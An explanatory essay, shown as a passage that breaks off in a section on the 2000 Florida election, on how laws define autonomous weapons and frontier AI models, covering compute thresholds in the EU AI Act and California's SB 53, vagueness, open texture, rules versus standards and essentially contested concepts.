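# Defining autonomous weapons and frontier AI systems in law: precision and dispute

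## What a legal definition has to do

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those that power chatbots and coding agents. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and legislatures in Europe and the United States have recently passed laws on frontier models. Both efforts need definitions, since nobody can obey or enforce a duty on "frontier models" without knowing which models it covers. People disagree about how to write these definitions, and some doubt they can be precise.

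Many statutory definitions have no legal effect on their own. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines "model weight" (a numerical parameter that training adjusts), but nobody has a legal duty merely because a model has weights. The statute's definition of "frontier model" does create a duty, because a company that releases such a model has to publish a report on it. This is a trigger definition, meaning that legal duties or prohibitions apply when it is met. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the problems with leaving the key term undefined: cautious firms do more than the law requires, others unwittingly do less and face penalties, and the public gets weaker protection and more litigation.

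### The two cases

United Nations guidance describes autonomous weapons systems as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Countries already develop and use such weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, discuss regulating them in Geneva under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a text describing LAWS. In November a conference of the parties gave the group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Lausanne law professor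 Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. So as of December 2026 no treaty duty depends on the Geneva description. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any others, and Russia argued at the conference that it already governs autonomous technologies. Some states also have their own policies, which have definitional problems too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

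Developers of frontier models already have legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model) must test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. It describes these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since enacted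 laws with a matching definition, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an opinion piece for a think tank that favours narrower coverage.

### Taking a trigger definition apart

Article 51 of the AI Act is a good example because most of the parts that make its definition work are visible in the text, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 51* page.

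The main definition covers general-purpose AI models, a term that also needs defining. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows that some models meeting these criteria may not qualify and that some models may qualify without meeting them, so the main definition depends on a second one that is fairly imprecise.

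The property tested is "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these directly, so Article 51 uses a measurable proxy, the total computation used in training, and sets a threshold for it. Above 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that there are two layers of proxy, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk.

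A legal definition also has to use a condition that can be assessed when the duty begins. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore begin before training has finished. This works for compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, but would work badly for capabilities, which usually become measurable only once the model exists.

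According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the exclusions cover research, development and prototyping before release, and AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the second exclusion, autonomous weapons need their own law even in Europe. An exclusion can also be as hard to apply as the rule it limits. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, makes this complaint about the security exclusion, because national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

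Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. The provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including one below the threshold. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

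SB 53 has the same parts with different contents. It covers a "foundation model", which has broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. That count is the legal test for a foundation model, so a developer cannot exempt a model by showing that it is harmless. The statute applies from the start of training, because it covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model that is meant to pass the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

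### The qualities of a good definition

Drafters can get each of these parts wrong. The most useful list of requirements for judging them comes from *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019). Schuett derived most of them from higher-ranking EU and US law, and was concerned with what a law regulates rather than whom it regulates or where and when it applies.

A legal definition must first fit the law's purpose, which Schuett divides into two requirements. The definition must not cover cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, which in the EU follows from the principle of proportionality. It must also cover the cases that the objective does give reason to regulate, or the law will be ineffective.

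A definition is precise if it is clear whether a given case falls under it. It is intelligible (Schuett's word is "understandable") if people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it. Both requirements rest on the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

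Practicability and durability ("flexibility" in the paper) are matters of good legislative practice more than of constitutional law. A definition is practicable if people can easily apply it using information they normally have. A precise definition can still be impracticable, like a 3.5-tonne bridge limit for a driver who doesn't know what the lorry weighs. A durable definition survives technical change. American export controls of the 1990s lacked durability because they defined "supercomputer" by theoretical operations per second, and ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding the threshold.

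Schuett tested existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" against this list and found them durable but badly over-inclusive and vague. Schuett argued that courts' experience with vague words does not resolve the problem, because "AI" is among the vaguest terms and leaving its meaning to judges makes the task no easier. Schuett proposed dropping the term and defining a law's scope by the sources of risk, which are techniques, applications and capabilities, preferably in combination. For example, a law might cover facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning.

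Schuett rates capabilities well on precision, but the supporting example, whether a system can physically manipulate its surroundings, is an easy one. The rating may not apply to "high impact capabilities", which are a matter of degree across many tasks. Schuett expected any definition of general intelligence to be highly vague.

The requirements also conflict. A broad description of a technique will last longer than a narrow one but be less precise. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The department must aim for definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Simplicity is close to Schuett's practicability, but early notice and outside verification are additions. They matter a good deal when a handful of companies hold the information.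 They also favour definitions based on compute over those based on capability, whatever the effect on fit.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A legal definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems that the law's purpose does not reach, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that the purpose does reach. Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems are dangerous in the way a law is meant to address. Inspectors can't see danger directly, so the drafters rank all 100 on a measurable scale that tracks danger imperfectly. They then consider two cut-offs.

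| | Systems covered | Dangerous and covered | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| High cut-off | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The low cut-off makes 22 mistakes, covering 21 harmless systems and missing one dangerous one. The high cut-off makes 6, covering two harmless systems and missing four dangerous ones. Over-inclusion imposes what Maldonado calls "a compliance tax" of audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, while under-inclusion leaves a dangerous system outside the rules. If missing one dangerous system is *w* times as bad as burdening one harmless system, the weighted total is 21 + *w* for the low cut-off and 2 + 4*w* for the high one. The two are equal when *w* is 19/3, or about 6.3. Anyone who puts *w* at 3 should prefer the high cut-off (14 against 24), and anyone who puts it at 10 should prefer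 the low one (31 against 42). Both cut-offs are perfectly precise, but further study of the 100 systems' scores will not determine the right value of *w*.

Moving the cut-off along an imperfect scale reduces over-inclusion at the expense of more under-inclusion, or the reverse. A better scale could reduce both. A second test can also help, but its effect depends on how the drafters combine it with the first. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The second test guarded against under-inclusion, since it would have caught efficient models with modest training runs. The final version covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded the compute threshold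 *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Large models would therefore have become exempt once computing was cheap enough, which limited over-inclusion.

The EU's procedure does something similar case by case. In the example, rebuttal would exempt some of the 21 harmless systems, and designation could cover the dangerous one that the low cut-off missed. But firms can't be sure from the number alone whether a system will be covered.

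### Applying a definition and accepting it

This arithmetic assumed that everyone agrees which 10 systems are dangerous. Often they don't, and then two questions get mixed up. The first is whether lawmakers can define a technology precisely enough for officials and firms to tell whether a system is covered. The second is whether those officials and firms accept that it should be.

A speed limit shows that a rule can be precise and still disputed. If the limit is 50 km/h, a driver doing 60, a police officer and a judge can all work out that the driver is over it. Residents may still want 30, and commuters 70. Someone else may object to using a fixed speed at all, because 50 is too fast in fog and too slow on an empty road at noon. An ambulance service will care mainly about the exemptions. All of them know what the limit is. If the sign instead read "drive at a reasonable speed", hardly anyone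 would object to the rule, but many drivers couldn't tell whether they were keeping it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also describes a real case involving electric motors. A US statute provided for energy-efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but did not define exactly how small. In 2010 the Department of Energy set the range at 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be "small". In 2011 a federal court upheld the rule, finding the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. The numerical range made "small" easy to apply, since a 2-horsepower motor clearly fell within it, but did not reduce the manufacturers' opposition.

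A legal definition can be hard to apply because of borderline cases or inventions its drafters did not foresee. It can also be hard to agree on, either because the parties' interests conflict or because it relies on what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, evaluative ideas whose proper use people dispute endlessly, each side with its reasons. These two problems are easy to confuse in a negotiation, because a party that dislikes a rule has an incentive to call it unclear. One rough check is to have the opposing sides each sort the same list of systems under the proposed wording. If their results match, the wording works and they disagree about something else. If people who want the same outcome sort the systems differently, the wording is at fault.

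By that standard, the Geneva agreement of September 2026 is weak evidence either way. The states agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems when no duty depended on it, so the United States and Russia could still oppose a mandate for binding rules two months later.

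## Vagueness and open texture

Two people who want the same law may still disagree about which weapons or models its wording covers. Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture can all cause this, and each needs a different remedy. Generality does no harm by itself, though critics often blame it too.

A term is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. "Lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon systems" can mean built to kill people or merely able to kill them, and a drone designed to destroy radar stations is lethal only in the second sense. "Model" can mean one set of trained weights or a product line sold under one name. To remove the ambiguity, the drafter only has to say which meaning applies.

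A term is general if it covers things of many kinds. "Weapon" covers both sea mines and rifles. "A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations" covers both models that write code and models that make videos. This variety does not make it unclear whether the term covers each of them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002), a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Such cases create doubt about whether the term applies. A missile that searches a whole sea for warships selects its own target, while one fired at a particular ship doesn't. A missile fired at a group of three ships, which homes in on whichever it detects first, is a borderline case. Similarly, "one of the most capable models of its time" clearly includes the leading model, but it is doubtful whether it includes the fifteenth-best.

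Missing information can look like vagueness. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from relative ones, which are unclear only under a particular method of inquiry. An outsider may not know whether a model passed 10^26 operations, but the developer's records would show it, so the solution is to require disclosure rather than reword the law. Whether the fifteenth-best model counts as "frontier" would remain unclear even if everyone had all its test scores.

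Open texture concerns cases that have not arisen. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term as open-textured if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the term nor any fact about the object determines whether the term applies. Definitions of autonomous weapons that include "once activated" tend to assume that a person activates the weapon. If a command program launched weapons on its own schedule, existing usage might not settle what counted as activation. "Trained" similarly suggests a process that ends before people start using the model. It is unclear what the word would cover if a model kept learning from every conversation and no two copies stayed the same.

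### One more operation

Vague terms give rise to an old puzzle called the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives a short version: a million grains make a heap, "heap" has no sharp boundary, and so, absurdly, one grain makes a heap. The same argument works for training compute, if everything else about the models stays the same:

1. A model trained with 10^23 operations is not a frontier model.
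2. If a model trained with *N* operations is not a frontier model, neither is a model trained with *N* + 1.
3. Therefore a model trained with 10^27 operations is not a frontier model.

The first premise is safe, since 10^23 operations is only the European Commission's rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model. The second seems just as safe, because no test could detect the effect of a single operation. But the conclusion exempts a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. The argument also works with larger steps. Increases of 1% get from 10^23 to 10^27 in 926 steps, and few people would call one model "frontier" but not another because of a 1% difference. The same reasoning run backwards from 10^27 makes the 10^23 model a frontier model.

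Mahtani lists three popular responses. According to the epistemic theory, the second premise is false at one exact value of *N*, but nobody can discover which. According to the degree theory, truth comes in degrees, so each step is slightly less than wholly true and the losses accumulate over the 926 steps. Supervaluationists call a statement true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Each of those ways sets a cut-off, so it is true that a cut-off exists, but no particular number is the cut-off under all of them. A drafter needn't choose between these theories, since a developer can't use any of them to find the line.

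A statute can make the second premise false. Under California's SB 53, a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations falls outside the definition, and a model trained with one more falls inside it. The statute replaces the ordinary word "frontier" with a technical term spelled the same way, which is much easier to apply, but it doesn't reveal a boundary that the ordinary word already had.

No one can tell whether a model just above the stipulated threshold is more dangerous than one just below it, yet only the first model's developer has to publish a report. A developer can also plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. If estimates of compute can be wrong by 5%, a developer whose estimate is within about 5% of the threshold won't know which side the model is on, though better bookkeeping would help. A precise number also doesn't define the words around it, such as those specifying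 what counts towards the total.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers usually discuss these problems through an example from H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, since otherwise people couldn't communicate rules at all. He called these instances the "core of settled meaning". General words also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which resemble the standard ones in some respects and differ in others.

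Deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, because it can start only after someone has decided, for example, whether roller skates are vehicles. Hart thought that whoever decides this must take responsibility for the decision, and that a sound decision rests on some idea of what the law ought to be. Officials don't need such an idea to decide cases in the core. If Hart is right, a definition with a wide penumbra can still work well, as long as most of the weapons or models people build are in the core.

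Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that even the core works this way. In his example, some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it ugly and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller used the example to attack the idea that language alone fixes a core. He would have had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra, as Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park*.

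Fuller argued that a rule seems easy to apply when it would cover the case on any plausible view of its purpose. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the authorities want quiet or safety. In another of Fuller's examples, a statute fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man, release the first and remain faithful to the statute. A treaty banning the possession of autonomous weapons would raise the same question about purpose if a museum displayed a working one.

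Fuller admitted that reading a statute for its purpose is risky. A judge might reason that a statute against selling absinthe aims to promote health, that absinthe is healthy, and that the statute therefore requires its sale. Fuller answered that a statute's structure limits how a judge can use its purpose, but conceded that structure has a penumbra too. The risk is serious when the people applying a definition have a lot to gain from escaping it. Any developer could say that the law was meant for dangerous models and that its own model is safe. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this argument and SB 53 doesn't, so SB 53 is closer to Hart's picture of the core.

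An English court decided a real case of this kind in *Garner v Burr*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses. A farmer had moved a chicken coop on wheels along a road, and the law required vehicles on roads to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the Lord Chief Justice held that the coop was a vehicle for this purpose because the law was there to protect road surfaces. According to the encyclopedia, both sides understood the word "vehicle" equally well but disagreed about what Parliament had done by using it in that law.

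People sometimes disagree about the word itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people give different answers about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and even the same person can be inconsistent. Such inconsistency is useful evidence for drafters, because if an official sorts the same list of weapons twice and gets different results, conflicting interests are probably not the reason.

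In an experiment on how people apply rules when wording and purpose conflict, 272 volunteers considered a restaurant's "no dogs" rule, introduced after a dog had bothered customers. Of the volunteers, 97% thought that a misbehaving dog broke the rule, 48% thought that a guide dog did, and 7% thought that a goldfish did. Vagueness can't explain the split over the guide dog, because everyone knows that a guide dog is a dog.

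A second experiment separated wording from purpose more carefully. In it, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including Hart's park rule and Fuller's station rule. Under a "no shoes in the house" rule meant to keep the floor clean, for example, brand-new shoes violate the wording but not the purpose, while muddy bare feet violate the purpose but not the wording. The estimated probability that a volunteer would judge the rule broken was 62% for cases like the new shoes (over-inclusion) and 22% for cases like the muddy feet (under-inclusion). Volunteers with legal training showed the same pattern.

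A later experiment with 364 people complicates this apparent support for Hart. When the questionnaire also asked whether the person deserved moral blame, average agreement that the person had broken the rule was 4.58 out of 7 for over-inclusion and 3.45 for under-inclusion. Without the question about blame, the averages were about the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. People seem to read a rule more literally when they can express their moral view separately. The volunteers came from social media and judged simplified cases, so the result may not apply to regulators. If it does, a separate procedure for arguing that a model is harmless, like the EU's, might also help officials apply the threshold as written.

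### Unforeseen cases

These cases all involve familiar things such as trucks, dogs and shoes, but Waismann was interested in stranger ones. Suppose a creature looks and behaves exactly like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used "cat" does not settle whether it is a new species or a very odd cat. Waismann made the same point about gold, which seems to have an exact definition. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit an unknown kind of radiation. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot", Waismann wrote. Hart later borrowed the term for law but used it in a looser sense, closer to ordinary vagueness.

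Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when an assumption stops being true. They discuss the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the pregnancy. Reproductive technology separated the two roles, and the existing meaning of the word didn't determine which woman was the mother. Earlier speakers hadn't been careless in leaving this open, because they had no reason to decide it.

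Even if words for natural kinds avoid this problem, as many philosophers think, that would not help much in defining weapons and AI models. These are artefacts, and no underlying natural structure settles which of them are "autonomous" or "frontier". On the philosophers' view, "gold" refers to whatever has the right atomic structure, and science will settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on the underlying metaphysics. A compute threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because although it fixes a number of operations, future methods may make it unclear which operations belong to the training of which model.

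Open texture also limits the sorting test, because the list can only include systems that somebody has thought of. Two delegations might sort 200 existing weapons identically and still not know how to classify a new one.

When an unforeseen case arises, revising the definition is easy in principle. Shapiro and Roberts write that speakers can decide the case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". For a law, someone with the authority to do this must act, and quickly if the technology is changing fast. California's legislature can amend SB 53 by an ordinary vote, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a change. An unforeseen case is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty negotiated in the CCW than for a state law, even if the two definitions are equally good when adopted.

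### Whether law can avoid vagueness

In *El derecho es necesariamente vago*, the Spanish translation of a 2001 paper, Timothy Endicott argues that a legal system must contain vague laws.

First, precision isn't always desirable. A fixed blood-alcohol limit tells police and courts clearly when a driver has broken the law, but alcohol affects some drivers more than others, so the limit is bound to treat some of them arbitrarily. Endicott doesn't oppose such limits. A ban on unreasonably risky driving would be arbitrary in another way, since it would leave drivers subject to whatever officials considered reasonable. Lawmakers have to decide when precision is worth the arbitrary treatment it causes.

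Second, precise wording doesn't guarantee precise law. A traffic rule may require drivers to stop at a precisely marked line when the light is red, but courts will still excuse some drivers who acted out of necessity, under duress or by mistake, and those grounds are vague. Officials will also find more reasons to soften a precise rule if it often produces arbitrary results.

In the third and most ambitious part, Endicott argues that any legal system has to regulate violence and that no precise standard can do this. A ban on applying more than 100 newtons of force to a human body would fail to distinguish a car ride from a shooting. Listing every form of violence wouldn't work either, because people would invent others, and well before the list was complete it would be too long to guide anyone. Lawmakers therefore need abstract terms such as "dangerous" and "reasonable", which cover acts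 with no measurable feature in common.

Endicott's conclusion is about whole legal systems, and he accepts that individual laws can be precise, so a particular definition need not be vague. The argument matters more for autonomous weapons than for frontier models, because rules on the use of force in war must cover the variety of cases that makes the 100-newton rule unworkable. A rule about which models require a published report can use training compute, a feature they all share.

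Endicott also points out that a vague word causes no trouble when there are no borderline cases. "Bald" is vague, but it divides a room clearly if everyone there has either a full head of hair or none. Similarly, if every model on the market had been trained with either 10^24 or 10^27 operations, "trained with a very large amount of compute" would work as well as a numerical threshold. The phrase would become unclear once developers trained models with amounts in between, and a legal duty would give them a reason to do so.

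Vague terms can also have advantages. Endicott notes that tax rates are precise but that lawmakers define "income" in abstract terms, because a precise list would show people how to avoid tax by being paid in a form that wasn't on it. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* defends words like "reasonable" because they require people to think about their own conduct, which may show more respect for their intelligence than a fixed limit does. But a person's honest judgment of what is reasonable may differ from that of the official who enforces the law. Some philosophers argue that the benefit comes from "reasonable" covering many considerations at once, and that borderline cases are a side effect that contributes nothing to it.

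### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a command like "do not exceed 50 km/h" a rule and one like "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis (Kaplow 1992), distinguishes them by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or leave a court or regulator to decide afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to find the right answer in advance, but standards usually take more work to comply with and enforce, because each person, and later each judge, has to find it again.

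How often a law applies matters because lawmakers pay only once to write it, while the other costs recur each time it applies. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Legal advice, for each model | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Regulator's decision, for one model in ten | $20,000 | $120,000 |

The rule costs $1.8 million more to write than the standard. For each model, it saves $45,000 in advice and an average of $10,000 in enforcement, so it recovers the extra cost after 33 models. A speed limit governs that many drivers within minutes, but five developers who each release four models a year would take about 20 months to release 33. If technical change made the rule obsolete after a year, it would have saved only $1.1 million, and the standard would have been cheaper.

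On these costs alone, a standard is better suited to a field that has few developers and changes quickly. But even $50,000 for legal advice is trivial next to a training run that costs over $100 million, so the choice should mostly depend on how the law affects conduct. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. This matters less for large developers, who have lawyers, than for small firms that might guess. Timing probably matters more, because if a regulator decides what was reasonable only after a developer has released a dangerous model, the decision may come too late to prevent harm.

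Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can have ten conditions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. People who complain that a compute threshold covers harmless models are objecting to its simplicity, so a more detailed rule might satisfy them as well as a standard would.

Kaplow's model assumes the regulator knows what compliance will cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* drops this assumption. Under a standard, firms act first, so the regulator can infer their costs from what they do and set more suitable requirements. But firms that guess the requirements wrong have to pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjusting is cheap. A developer can revise its testing procedures fairly cheaply but can't get back the money spent on a training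 run. That supports using a rule to decide which models the law covers and standards for what their developers must do. The European and Californian laws roughly follow this pattern, with a number in the definition and broader language in duties such as managing catastrophic risk.

It is harder to say whether rules suit autonomous weapons. Governments adopt new types of weapon fairly rarely, but soldiers may use each type thousands of times. That frequency seems to favour rules for use, provided the cases are similar enough for one answer to serve them all. An attack on a tank in a desert may need a different answer from an attack on a tank beside a school.

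### Fair notice

The American void-for-vagueness doctrine can prevent a legislature from using a standard even when it prefers one. Under the doctrine, courts strike down laws that leave ordinary people guessing at what is forbidden. It aims to give people fair notice and to stop police, prosecutors and juries from making up their own rules.

The doctrine allows considerable vagueness. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability under competition law even though it depended on whether a restraint of trade was "undue", a matter of degree. The Court is also more lenient when a law regulates business or carries only civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld a town's licence requirement for selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, partly because businesses can be expected to read the relevant law and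 can ask the authorities to clarify it. The same is true of frontier developers, and SB 53's penalties are civil, so a vagueness challenge to its 10^26 threshold would probably fail.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down for vagueness a clause in a federal statute that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing each crime and estimate how risky it was, and after years of trying they still couldn't do so consistently. The Court rejected the argument that a law is valid as long as some cases clearly fall under it, so a Hartian core of clear cases isn't enough to save a criminal statute. But it didn't object to laws that ask whether a particular person's actual conduct was too risky. By analogy, a crime of releasing a model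 "of a type that poses serious risk" would be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than a crime of releasing a particular model despite test results showing that it was dangerous.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly requires that people be able to foresee which acts will make them criminally liable, if necessary with a lawyer's help. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicines argued that the legal definition of "medicinal product" was too unclear. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the definition had grey areas but found no violation, noting that people who carry on a trade can be expected to take special care in assessing its risks.

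Courts that try war crimes have less freedom to interpret vague terms. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore use broader language for the duties of governments, which can negotiate over what it means, than for any crime a soldier might be charged with.

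## Essentially contested concepts

People sometimes reject a definition they can easily apply, possibly because they all value what the term stands for but value different features of it. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disputes over some such terms never end, even among reasonable people who know all the facts. If "meaningful human control" or "frontier" is one of these terms, clearer drafting won't be enough to produce agreement.

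Gallie's paper starts with two disputes about a painting. In the first, one person says it is in oils and another says tempera. They agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint to find out. In the second, they argue about whether the painting is a work of art, and they may agree on every physical fact but still disagree about how to use the term. Gallie thought disputes of the second kind could be genuine because both sides have respectable reasons and evidence, even though no argument will settle them.

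### The seven conditions

Gallie explained the idea with an invented sport, a kind of skittles with no scores, judges or final. One team relies mainly on speed, another on direction and a third on spin. Spectators call a team "the champions" if they think it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters still call their own side the true champions and try to convert everyone else. Every bowl needs some speed, direction and spin, so all the supporters value the same features but disagree about how much each one matters.

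An essentially contested concept has to meet seven conditions:

1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, ranking its parts in different orders of importance, and none of these rankings is absurd.
4. It is open: the achievement can change a good deal as circumstances change, and nobody can predict how.
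5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All the parties derive their use from an original exemplar, such as an admired team or tradition, whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement better than anything else would.

Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. He added two more, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, because a merely confused word, which people use for two different things without noticing, could meet the first five.

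Gallie's real examples were democracy, art, social justice and the Christian life. Democracy can mean chiefly that a majority can remove the government, that all citizens have an equal chance of holding office, or that citizens constantly take part in politics. People expect more or less of a democracy as circumstances change. Those who use the word in these rival ways all appeal to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and many movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution. Gallie declined to say whether competition between these uses improves democracy or merely worsens other conflicts.

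Gallie's other examples fit his conditions to different degrees. The Christian life fits best, because every denomination accepts the same exemplar. Art has several independent traditions, so its exemplar is harder to identify. Social justice seems to have only two rival descriptions, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating to give everyone a decent life. Gallie conceded that none of the four meets every condition perfectly, so a term can qualify without doing so.

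### Concepts and conceptions

Political philosophers often describe such disputes by distinguishing a concept from rival conceptions of it. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, traces the most influential version of this distinction to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. According to Rawls, everyone who argues about justice shares the concept of just institutions as ones that draw no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Their conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. A utilitarian and a Rawlsian can therefore disagree about what is just without merely using the word differently.

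The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin adopted the distinction for law. In his account of interpretation, people identify a practice, attribute a purpose to it, and then revise the practice to suit that purpose. Two judges may start from the same practice and arrive at different rules because they think it serves different purposes. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) recommends looking for rival conceptions whenever a legal argument depends on an idea such as equality or causation.

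The distinction between a concept and its conceptions fits "meaningful human control", the usual term for the control over weapons that many governments and campaigners want people to keep. The shared concept might be that people, not machines, decide enough about each use of force. "Enough" is then open to interpretation, like "arbitrary" and "proper" in Rawls's formula, and each conception has to define it.

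Brun accepts that the distinction works in some cases, such as debates about who should have the vote, but doubts that it works in general. Sometimes the shared core is only a broader category. Two governments might agree that an autonomous weapon is one that does something without a person, while one means any weapon that finds its own target and the other means only weapons that set their own goals. Their agreement on the broad description would make the misunderstanding harder to notice. In other cases, the core itself is disputed. Philosophers who argue about freedom disagree even about its logical form, that is, whether a person is simply free, free from something, or free from something to do something. In *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, Bosworth goes further and suggests that every attempt to identify what unites the rival conceptions backfires.

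### The rule of law in Florida

The best-known legal application of the theory concerns the 2000 US presidential election. Waldron's *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* begins with the observation that nearly everyone in the fight over Florida's ballots appealed to the rule of law. Katherine Harris, Florida's secretary of state and a co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign there, certified that Bush had won by 537 votes and called the rule of law the true victor. Critics thought that certification by a partisan official had undermined it. Some commentators saw the lawsuits as the rule of law in action, while James Baker, on Bush's side, said that at some point the lawyers had to go home.

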